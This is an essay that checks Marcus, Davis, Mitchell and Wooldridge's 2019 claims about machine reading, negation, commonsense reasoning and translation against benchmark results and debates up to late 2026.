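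GPT-4 did better. *Text understanding in GPT-4 vs humans* (Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani, 2024) reports its results on an established comprehension test that includes questions about what the text implies but doesn't state. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people, though the difference was not statistically significant because people were near the maximum score. On harder passages from admission tests, it did considerably better than the students the tests were written for. An established test may well have been in GPT-4's training data, so these scores could be somewhat inflated.

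### Why rerunning the wallet story would prove little

A model that answered all five *Farmer Boy* questions correctly today might be reproducing answers from its training data. The novel was published in 1933, and Marcus and Davis's chapter explains the answers to the first three questions. That compromises the test more than the usual leak, in which a critic posts a question along with a machine's wrong answer.

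In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that models remember a lot about well-known books. They had a language model draft 11,584 questions about 103 novels, then tested questions on four leading models without showing them the books. They discarded any question that at least one of the four answered correctly, and that step alone removed most of the drafts.

Altered versions of the passage would be more informative, and Marcus and Davis suggest some. If Almanzo says he has found his grandmother's wallet, Mr. Thompson has no reason to panic. If a mugger had taken Mr. Thompson's wallet at knifepoint, he would have known it was gone before Almanzo spoke. A model that only repeated the chapter's explanation would get these versions wrong.

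The best test would pair each question with an altered version that has a different answer, and give credit only when the model gets both right. NoCha, a test of 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about recent novels, is scored this way. The blogger Scott Alexander took a simpler precaution in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* by running a similar example alongside each of Marcus's published prompts.

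### Whole novels

Du and colleagues were left with 1,124 questions, which make a fairly clean test of reading, though they probably lean towards obscure details. The English novels average over 250,000 tokens. Given the whole book, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, got 79.6% right, while no model got more than 11.7% without the book. Du and colleagues checked 100 of the items by hand and found that five were not fully correct, so a perfect reader would score only about 95%.

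Other tests of long fiction have given mixed results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 100% on stories of 128,000 tokens from the writing site Fiction.live, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. According to the research group Epoch AI, the questions require a grasp of what characters believe and of what the text only implies, but there are only 36 questions. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) found that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of novels beyond 64,000 tokens. It asked for plot summaries, the state of the story's world and how much time had passed, which is probably harder than answering one question. *LitVISTA* (2026) also found that leading models struggled to grasp how a literary narrative fits together as a whole.

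Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant passage. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions about long fiction correctly when given the relevant chapter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one. Opus had helped vet the questions, so Gemini's score is the better evidence. When a standard search method selected the text instead, both models scored 17.6%.

Few of these tests measure how well people do, but Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, compare models with human experts. They gave models a whole novel and a piece of criticism with a quotation missing, and asked for the quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.5%, beating the human experts, but the best model with publicly downloadable weights scored 29.1%.

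### The word "not"

The chapter has held up best on negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted "not" or an equivalent, and checked whether the answer changed. On average, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer about 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. For example, a model might still say Madrid when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

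These questions are odd, however. Hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain, and a person asked this without context might well take "not" for a typing error, whereas someone who asks for a restaurant that is not McDonald's clearly means the "not". So the 52% is a poor guide to how often a model would make Siri's mistake.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report results that are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. They gave six open models unfinished statements, such as one about an animal that cannot fly, and checked which of two endings each model gave the higher probability. The models were right 92–97% of the time without the negation but only 45–58% of the time with it, when guessing would give 50%. Adding the negation shifted the odds towards the right ending in at least 95% of cases, but often by too little to change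 the answer. In two smaller models, Zhou and colleagues found that the middle of the network builds something like a representation of "not gas", which favours "solid" and "liquid", while later layers shift the prediction back towards words that usually go with "gas". Switching off some of the later layers' attention, the mechanism that carries information between words, raised one model's score from 45% to 66%.

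Marcus and Davis were partly right about why "not" is hard, since word associations get in the way. They were also right that networks don't naturally make a list and cross things off it. Yoon and colleagues found that the open models they examined instead weaken the original answer and strengthen a default alternative, such as Paris. But networks can learn to do better, since a new training objective reduced the errors.

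Wording matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as "not". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked models about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably sheltered both terrorists and civilians. The open models endorsed firing every time, even when a simple negation reversed the question.

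### The verdicts

The claim that no AI yet devised could reliably answer such questions *held*. GPT-3 was far more capable than anything available in January 2019, and it still clearly missed four of McCarthy's 25 questions. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and four questions.

The "just fantasy" sentence also *held*, because Marcus and Davis wrote "for now" and allowed that the task might be possible someday. But it was a poor guide to the following years. A model that can answer questions about a 250,000-token novel can process many newspaper articles at once, so asking it to compare two papers' coverage is no longer fantasy. The claim about contracts, articles and reports *held* too, because it described what people could not "yet" automate. The scores on novels are less reassuring for contracts and patients' charts, where missing one detail in five could have serious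 consequences.

The timing claim *partly held*. If "robust machine reading" means understanding a children's story, the claim failed, because GPT-4 came out four years and two months after Marcus and Davis finalised their text. But the chapter also describes the reading machine they dream of as able to answer essentially any reasonable question about what it has read. Models did not score well on whole novels until 2025, over six years after the text was finalised, and it is debatable whether even those scores show "robust" reading.

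Marcus has continued to count reading among the tasks AI has not solved. Marcus (2022) listed five tests for artificial general intelligence, compiled with Davis, and one was to answer questions about a novel reliably. Marcus's bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, includes a similar task. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 99% chance, on a related question, that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

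The claim that deep learning would not solve the problem *failed*. Marcus and Davis illustrated the problem with a page of Wilder and a few lines of newspaper, and deep learning now handles passages like these about as well as people do. One could still defend the claim by taking "solve" to mean perfect reliability, which no system has reached. GPT-3 had no separate parser, store of facts or problem solver, the components McCarthy had thought such a program would need.

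Marcus and Davis were wrong about where the training data would come from. They pointed out that no collection of questions and answers was nearly as large as the collections of translated documents behind Google Translate, and that any such collection would cover only a tiny sample of possible questions. That was true, but networks later learned most of what they needed by predicting ordinary text, which contains stories, explanations and some questions with their answers.

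The claim about the bulge in Mr. Thompson's pocket *failed* too. Marcus and Davis wrote that such a question was "not even part of the paradigm", but by 2021 GPT-3 could often answer similar questions sensibly when people asked them in plain English. Asked what would have happened if the salesman, Mr. Hug, had been Superman, it said he could have flown out of the lift shaft. It did worse on questions that required careful deduction, and wrongly said that the lift would have crushed Mr. Hug if he had been on the second floor.

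The claim about "not" *held*. It was true of 2019 systems, and the 2026 tests suggest that negation is still unusually hard for language models. An assistant that looked up nearby restaurants on a map service and filtered out every McDonald's would not be a counterexample, because it would be using the list operation that Marcus and Davis recommended.

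## Whether larger networks would stop making basic errors: Marcus and Davis after 2019

The wallet story illustrated Marcus and Davis's broader argument in *Rebooting AI* that deep learning would not become trustworthy just by getting more data and larger networks. They wanted machines to combine what they learned from examples with explicit knowledge of time, space, causes and people, and to reason over that knowledge with symbols and rules. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) called for a "hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach" centred on cognitive models. A cognitive model is a program's internal description of who and what is present and what has happened to them, which the program updates as a story or scene goes on.

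Marcus and Davis's argument could be only partly right. Larger networks might stop making basic errors but still be too unreliable to trust. If they did become reliable, symbols might not be the reason.

### Cookies, trophies and grape juice

Marcus tested GPT-2 in January 2020 for *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He credited it with producing fluent prose that mostly stayed on topic, without anyone writing rules about boats or eclipses. But it could not keep track of simple events. When a prompt put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". When another added one trophy to two, it gave the total as five. It correctly completed a prompt about someone who grew up in Athens with Greek as the language they spoke, but for a person from Mykonos it answered fluent Creole. It scored about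 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus had made. He concluded that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

OpenAI described GPT-3 four months later. In a post titled *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a user of the forum LessWrong soon reran the same examples as questions to GPT-3, which was playing the physicist Stephen Hawking. It handled all of them well.

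Marcus and Davis wrote new prompts for GPT-3, which Summers-Stay ran for them. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the prompts to be hard and had filtered them. They first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without recording how many.

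The magazine article, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), gave a more one-sided picture. It printed six main examples, all failures, and linked to the full list. In the best known, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer whose suit is stained goes to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that more data gives a more fluent approximation to language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

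Marcus and Davis expected people to object that a better prompt would get a better answer, and they tried one. Given a long introduction about dangerous mixtures and two options to choose from, GPT-3 correctly called the juice safe. They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. That is a good argument about reliability, but a weaker one for the claim that GPT-3 knew nothing about grape juice. Still, one correct choice between two options isn't much evidence that it did know something.

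### The argument with Scott Alexander

In June 2022, Scott Alexander used the same examples on Astral Codex Ten to argue the opposite. He described a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, lists trivial tasks that a new model fails and says they require true intelligence. A larger model then does them, and the critic finds slightly less trivial tasks. Alexander gave a newer GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. He scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 failures from the magazine article, giving half a point for an answer in which the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but had an apology ready for the judge. Alexander predicted that most such flaws would disappear within a year or two.

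Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that correcting an error in one example does not show that its underlying cause has been fixed. He accepted that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but in his view this was because they had seen more sequences of words, and they still had no model of the world behind the words. He also suspected that the published prompts might have entered the training data. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

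In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) also reran 80 of the old prompts on the newer version and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, a difference that could easily be chance. They pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. For example, GPT-3 correctly worked out in 2020 that six frogs on a log become seven if two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

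They marked some answers strictly. For a diner with soup but no spoon, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, but they failed the answer because it also suggested asking for a fork. They marked others generously, passing one in which a teaspoon of lubricant made cranberry juice "extremely sweet and syrupy". They agreed that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers and made subtler errors, which a count of passes and failures does not capture.

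Alexander declined the bet because he also expected GPT-4 to fail on many questions. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* he made a more general argument. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion, by an estimate he admitted was irresponsible. GPT-3 reasoned badly but better than GPT-2, so he saw no reason in its failures to think that a brain-sized network would reason badly too. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. Since nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks some component that adults have, he suggested that a network's model of the world may develop gradually as its pattern recognition deepens. He called himself close to 50-50 on this.

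In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making these blunders. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief except to show how well it could imitate such writing. People now use language models for both tasks.

Alexander had the stronger argument about what GPT-2's failures proved. Marcus was right that passing a known question is weak evidence that the underlying flaw is gone, but he gave no way to tell whether the flaw had been fixed or only the example. Without one, no amount of success would count against him. His bet did imply a test, though. If the flaw remains, a determined critic should be able to find new failures quickly, however many old ones have disappeared. Davis later ran tests much like this.

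### Davis moves to mathematics

Davis's list of his informal experiments includes no later rerun of the 80 prompts. His main tests of reasoning after 2022 were in mathematics and physics. In the summer of 2023, he and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote 105 high-school and college-level problems. They tested GPT-4 on these problems with two add-ons: Wolfram Alpha, which calculates and looks up facts, and Code Interpreter, which runs programs that GPT-4 writes. In the autumn of 2024, Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an early version of o1.

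| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha (2023) | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter (2023) | o1-preview (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 numerical problems by Davis | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 problems needing no calculation | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| 20 numerical problems by Aaronson | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Total fully correct, of 105 | 47 | 53 | 90 |

These figures come from Davis's *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024). The score of 24 out of 32 may be slightly too high, since his discussion describes errors on ten problems. The problems and answers had been online for a year, but he doubted that this had helped o1-preview much. He compared the model to a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and Wikipedia.

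In 2022 Davis and Marcus asked GPT-3 what an astronaut in the Moon's Sea of Tranquility would see when looking towards the Earth during a solar eclipse. GPT-3 described a black disk where the Sun should be. This is wrong because the Sun is behind the astronaut and lights up the Earth. By 2024 o1-preview answered every question of this kind about the Sea of Tranquility correctly, but it gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side of the Moon, where the Moon itself blocks any view of the Earth. The example supports both Marcus and Alexander, because the newer model no longer made the old error but made another when the question changed slightly.

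In June 2025 Davis wrote a set of 20 mathematics problems meant to be easy but unusual, including three from the earlier tests. o3 scored between 68% and 78%, o4-mini-high 65%, and o4-mini-high with web search about 83% (Davis 2025, *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*). All the 2025 models solved two of the old problems, about a pendulum and a rotated cube, that o1-preview had got wrong. None solved the third, about a satellite.

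All the models also failed a problem that Davis thought was visually obvious. One region is on the left of a page and another is on the right. One line cuts both regions in half by area. A second line has a third of the left region and three quarters of the right region below it. The task is to say where the lines can cross. Compared with the first line, the second has less of the left region below it and more of the right, so the lines must cross somewhere between the outer edges of the two regions. The models answered that the lines could cross anywhere.

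Even so, Davis, who described himself as a notorious AI sceptic, concluded that the technology had "largely mastered" mathematics at this level. He thought it would be laborious to collect many such problems that the best model got wrong, and most of the mistakes were ones a person might make. In 2022 Marcus had expected to break GPT-4 many times in a day. He meant everyday physical and causal reasoning rather than mathematics, but the two statements suggest that finding errors had become harder for critics.

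Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, complained in 2025 that Marcus had not kept up. Todd said GPT-4 could solve most of the problems that GPT-3 had failed, though he gave no count. He objected most to a recent post in which Marcus reported that ChatGPT had left states out of a table of all the US states. Marcus had used the free version, which ran a model from May 2024. Todd asked the paid reasoning model o1 for the same table, and it listed all 50. His criticism is fair to anyone who uses such errors to show what AI cannot do, but less fair to Marcus's view that the products are unreliable, because many people were using the free version.

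The claim that larger networks would keep making mistakes like those about cookies and grape juice was wrong. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from size, because reasoning models were also trained to work through a problem before answering, and GPT-3 was not. Marcus had seen an early hint of this in 2022, when people found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's answers. But Davis got a wrong answer with that prompt on his first try, when he asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and answered nine months.

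### Marcus's wagers

Marcus has been unusually willing to say what would prove him wrong. In 2022, after Elon Musk suggested that artificial general intelligence might arrive before 2029, Marcus proposed five things that AI would still be unable to do, and said he would lose if it managed three. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* describes the bet as purely hypothetical, because Musk had not responded. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a real bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four of the ten come from the Musk list. Nobody has officially ruled on any task, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement.

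| Task | Musk list | Brundage bet | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | yes | yes | Not demonstrated |
| Do the same for a new novel | yes | yes | Close, but not reliable on whole novels |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | yes | no | Not met |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | yes | yes | The length is feasible; "bug-free" is unproven |
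| Turn any published proof into a form that software can check | yes | yes | Close; AI has done this for some major proofs |
| Write short biographies without invented facts | no | yes | Often possible, but not reliable |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | no | yes | Often possible, but not reliable |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | no | yes | Unproven for "almost any" |
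| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | no | yes | Not met |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | no | yes | Not met |
| Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | no | yes | Arguable; AI has proved famous conjectures, but mathematics has no Nobel |

Brundage can miss at most two tasks and still win, and the books and screenplays could easily be those two, so Marcus could win even if AI is extremely capable by 2027. The film task is the oldest. Marcus first proposed a version of it in 2014. In *Not on the Best Path*, a 2025 interview with Hoffmann, he said that language models might get it right some of the time, but nowhere near as reliably as an average person.

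Marcus also published 25 forecasts for 2025. He was highly confident that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of that year, and that unreliability, invented facts and "reasoning flubs" would persist. In the same post, he wrote that most of his earlier forecasts had held up, but admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" because he had not expected them to give OpenAI another large round of funding.

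### A scorecard made by language models

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (Goldblatt, 2026) is the one attempt to score Marcus's whole record since 2022. Claude and ChatGPT worked separately to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's newsletter posts and score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Goldblatt then reconciled the results. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

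Goldblatt conceded in a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, that no person had checked the verdicts, and described the main weakness as "LLM-as-judge circularity", since language models were scoring claims about language models. ChatGPT compared 164 themes with documents published by AI companies, which are not neutral sources. The main scores came from Claude's own judgement, without a published table of evidence. Goldblatt said that the two methods agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as security flaws and predictions of a financial bubble, but not on the borderline ones.

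The choice of model could matter a good deal. In Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking company, five leading models rated 1,000 user-submitted claims and did not all agree on 63% of them. Any two of the models agreed between 53% and 75% of the time.

A commenter in the same discussion complained that Marcus makes obvious points, such as that language models make mistakes, and connects them to grand forecasts that nobody can test. A tally that gives each claim equal weight would reward this even if every claim were scored correctly. Many of the claims are also about companies and markets, so the overall result is poor evidence about *Rebooting AI*.

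### Whether today's systems are hybrids

Marcus and Davis wanted hybrid systems, and in a sense they got them. The language model in a 2026 product is still a neural network, but when it writes a program to add up a column of figures, an ordinary interpreter runs that program by exact rules that people wrote. When it drafts a proof for a proof checker such as Lean, the checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules of logic. Some of the people discussing Goldblatt's scores argued that coding agents are therefore exactly what Marcus had asked for, with a network supplying flexible guesses and conventional software constraining them. Others saw the added software as support for a model that can't be trusted by itself, and both descriptions seem accurate.

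Marcus may be moving towards the first view. According to *Gary Marcus*, a promotional profile from YesPress, in April 2026 he called Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM". He has long used the label "hybrid" broadly, applying it to Google Search and to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But if any network attached to conventional software qualifies, the prediction that successful AI would be hybrid rules out very little.

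Marcus's 2020 proposal put explicit knowledge and cognitive models at the centre of the system, where today's agents have a neural network. The network controls when the agent uses a calculator. It learned its information about things like cups and lawyers in training, rather than having people enter it by hand, and if it has anything like a model of the world, it learned that too.

Davis's tests give mixed evidence on how much the tools help. GPT-4 did better with them than without, but *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) found that it often could not formulate a problem so that the tool gave a useful answer. A year later o1-preview, which at the time could not run code or search the web, solved 90 of the same problems, against 47 and 53 for GPT-4 with the plug-ins. Better training of the network had achieved more than attaching a symbolic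 calculator to a weaker one. In 2025, however, o4-mini-high gained 18 percentage points when Davis switched on web search. He could not explain why searching would help with geometry, and OpenAI had published almost nothing about what the setting did.

Symbolic software also plays a less visible part in training. Conventional programs check a reasoning model's answers and reward the correct ones, so even a model that works without such software has learned partly from it. Proof checkers are the strongest example in Marcus and Davis's favor, because a mathematician who trusts a long machine-written proof after Lean has accepted it is relying on the checker and does not need to trust the network.

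The claim that trustworthy AI would need explicit symbols and rules *partly held*. Developers rely on symbolic tools where exactness matters, but the everyday knowledge that Marcus and Davis most wanted to write down came from training on text.

### Reliability in 2025 and 2026

Language models still invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. Developers have reduced this by having models look up documents before they answer, but have not eliminated it, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). Experts also miss these errors. In May 2026 *The New York Times* found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier that year the technology reporter Benj Edwards lost his job for publishing AI-invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent.

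These anecdotes don't give an error rate. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives one for a narrower problem, which is how often chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. In January NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 leading chatbots on ten such claims, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. That is a high rate for products that people use to look things up. But the false claims came from people rather than from the chatbots, and NewsGuard chose controversial topics, so the figure doesn't show how often a chatbot is wrong about ordinary matters.

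Performance is also uneven. In June 2026 Scientific American reported on a test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three university systems tried ten research problems in mathematics. At least one system essentially solved six or seven of them, which would have been remarkable a year earlier. The systems also produced "copious amounts of garbage", and the organisers had to pay experts to separate the good proofs from the bad. Models have solved much harder problems since then. But they are of little use to someone who can't check a proof if they can solve one problem brilliantly and then give a confident wrong answer to the next.

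Agents may have the same problem. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026), a weekly digest of research news, reported in March that agents keep getting more capable but not more reliable. Unreliability is a problem even when the output turns out to be right because, as Axios points out, checking it can use up the hours the tool saved.

These errors are mostly subtler than the one about grape juice. An invented quotation can look right even to an expert. But *Rebooting AI* is subtitled *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, and people who use these models for anything important still have to check the results. The claim that more data and larger networks would not produce trustworthy AI *held* up to late 2026, even though developers had by then gone well beyond scaling, adding new training methods and some of the symbolic tools that Marcus and Davis had wanted.

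## Translation, picture description and fiction: Melanie Mitchell and Michael Wooldridge

Translating a story takes much the same background knowledge as answering questions about it, because a translator who misses what the writer left unsaid will pick the wrong words. Mitchell illustrates this in *Artificial Intelligence* with a very short story. A man orders a hamburger cooked rare, and it arrives burned to a crisp. The waitress asks whether it is okay. "Oh, it's just great," he says, and storms out without paying. She yells after him, "Hey, what about the bill?", then shrugs and mutters, "Why is he so bent out of shape?"

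Mitchell asks whether the man ate the hamburger. The story doesn't say, but most readers are sure he didn't. They know that someone who wants rare meat won't want it burned, that "just great" is sarcastic here, and that people who storm out of restaurants are angry about something. A translator needs the same knowledge, because "rare" can also mean uncommon, a "bill" can be a proposed law, and "bent" isn't meant literally in the story.

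Around 2018 Mitchell had a program translate the story into several languages, then asked colleagues who spoke them to translate the results back into English. Most of the meaning was lost. For example, the waitress's bill had become a piece of legislation.

### Why the programs went wrong

Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016. In the design Mitchell describes, an encoder network turns a sentence into numbers, and a decoder network uses those numbers to write a sentence in the other language. Both networks learn from sentences that people have already translated. The program translates each sentence without using anything from the previous one.

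Some errors follow directly from this. A program given only "When it arrived, it was burned to a crisp" has no way to determine what "it" refers to, which matters in German, where the pronoun depends on the gender of the noun. But the waitress's question about the bill is in a sentence that contains the word "waitress", so the program had a clue to the meaning of "bill" and failed to use it.

*If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* gives two examples of Google Translate mistranslating a sentence that contained everything the program needed. It turned *Je mange un avocat pour le déjeuner* into "I eat a lawyer for lunch", because *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". It also translated "works" in "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays" as *fonctionne*, which is used for machines, instead of *travaille*, which is used for people.

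Marcus and Davis attribute the translation "lawyer" to the training data. Google Translate learned from documents such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which mention lawyers much more often than avocados. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *avocat* means "lawyer" 99 times out of 100, but the words "I eat a" are 1,000 times more likely to come before "avocado" than before "lawyer". The context then turns odds of 99 to 1 for "lawyer" into odds of 1,000 to 99, or about ten to one, for "avocado". Parliamentary debates may contain almost no sentences about eating, so a program trained on them learns that *avocat* usually means "lawyer" but not that "I eat a" makes "avocado" much more likely.

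By March 2019, Google Translate was translating the electrician sentence correctly. But it made the old mistake again when Marcus and Davis left off the full stop, put the sentence in brackets, or changed the electrician to an engineer. They expected problems like this to continue as long as "the basic nature of the algorithm" stayed the same.

A large language model has two advantages over such a program. It can take in the whole passage, so when it reaches "bill" it can use the hamburger, the table and the man leaving without paying. It has also learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text, including menus and recipes, instead of only from translated documents. Longer context helps with the burned "it", while the lawyer and electrician examples needed better general knowledge or better use of the sentence itself. When a Swedish-speaking reader of Mitchell's book gave the hamburger story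 to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, it translated "bill" as a restaurant bill and "bent out of shape" as the Swedish for "upset".

### Hofstadter's objection

In January 2018, Douglas Hofstadter criticized machine translation in an Atlantic article, *The Shallowness of Google Translate*. He asked Google Translate to put into French a passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". It produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the contrast because French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner. A translator who understood the situation would add something like *à lui* and *à elle* to show whose car was whose. Hofstadter concluded that the program was familiar only with strings of letters, not with situations.

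Another of Hofstadter's examples was a Chinese memoir. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* prints an output that renders one phrase as "Southern study walk". It notes that the last sentence of the passage was in Literary Sinitic, the classical written language, which the program probably did not recognise as Mandarin. Hofstadter could not understand the phrase at first either. Teach You Backwards' *South Study Walking*, a reprint of this part of his article, describes how he searched for it on Google and worked through several Chinese web pages. He learned that it was a Qing dynasty title for a scholar who assisted the emperor.

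This example doesn't support Hofstadter's explanation very well, because he learned the Chinese history he needed by reading, and a program that learns from text could in principle do the same. His description of the product's quality was better supported. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog post disputing parts of his argument, agrees that Google Translate did not usually match good human translators.

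### Wooldridge's list and the first paragraph of Proust

Wooldridge's *The Road to Conscious Machines* ranks tasks by how close computers were to doing them. Two of the tasks that machines still could not do, according to the Physics World review *Can a machine think?* (Curtis, 2020), were understanding a story well enough to answer questions about it and interpreting what is really happening in a picture. Wooldridge reportedly also classed human-level translation and writing interesting stories as "nowhere near solved".

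That phrase describes the state of research in about 2019. Most readers would also take it to mean that a solution was a long way off, so it is also a loose claim about timing.

In *Why AI Can’t Properly Translate Proust—Yet*, an extract from the book, Wooldridge gave the 2019 version of Google Translate the opening paragraph of *In Search of Lost Time*. He called this "an unreasonably difficult problem". The output began "Long time, I went to bed early" and had the narrator "blow my light". It also said he wanted to "ask the volume", mistranslating *poser*, which can mean asking a question as well as putting down a book.

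Eighteen consecutive words of the output, about waking half an hour later, are identical to the professional translation that Wooldridge prints beside it. So Google's training data probably included a published translation of Proust, yet the program still garbled the rest of the paragraph. Proust would be an even worse test of today's models, which have probably been trained on several translations and a good deal of commentary.

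Wooldridge argued that translating Proust requires knowledge of candles, French history, the literature of the period and Proust himself, and that a network like the one in Google Translate had none of this knowledge. He thought that a larger neural net, more processing power or more data would not be enough, and that a proper solution would need breakthroughs "at least as dramatic as deep learning itself". He suspected that these would involve explicitly represented knowledge.

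### Human translators against machines

WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, runs the best-known comparison of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. The organisers tested them on whole documents, mostly recent ones that the systems were unlikely to have seen, and chose the hardest where they had enough to choose from. Professional translators also translated the documents. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation as minor or major and scored each passage out of 100.

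| Translation | Human | Best machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
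| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Fifteen language pairs had a human translation, which came clearly first in five, tied for first in one, and ranked below at least one machine in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten. French, the language of most of the books' examples, was not included.

Machines did worse in some languages with less training text, though not in all of them. The human translator led by almost ten points in Icelandic, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, and those asked for Maasai often wrote Swahili. The Maasai scores are hard to interpret because the annotators barely agreed with each other and even the professional translation got less than 10 out of 100, so a machine could match it and still be of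 little use.

Surprisingly, literary text got the highest marks. In seven languages where a machine came first, the winning system scored between 87.0 and 98.8 on the literary passages. But the English text was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had not chosen it for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues note that annotators who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a machine could translate a great novelist well.

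The human translations had errors too. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined WMT's results for 2022 to 2024 and found marked errors in 19% to 87% of the human passages, depending on the language pair. WMT's translators were professionals, but their work had not necessarily been edited to the standard of a published book. Kim and colleagues also found that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs they examined for 2024.

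Mitchell was sceptical of technology companies' claims of human-level translation because these relied on limited human checks and on automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human version. She also thought the programs did best on short, tidy sentences. WMT's 2025 comparison addresses most of these objections, since people judged long passages within whole documents. But she was right to distrust automatic scores. They ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, while human annotators ranked it considerably lower. Its developers had used similar scores to train it.

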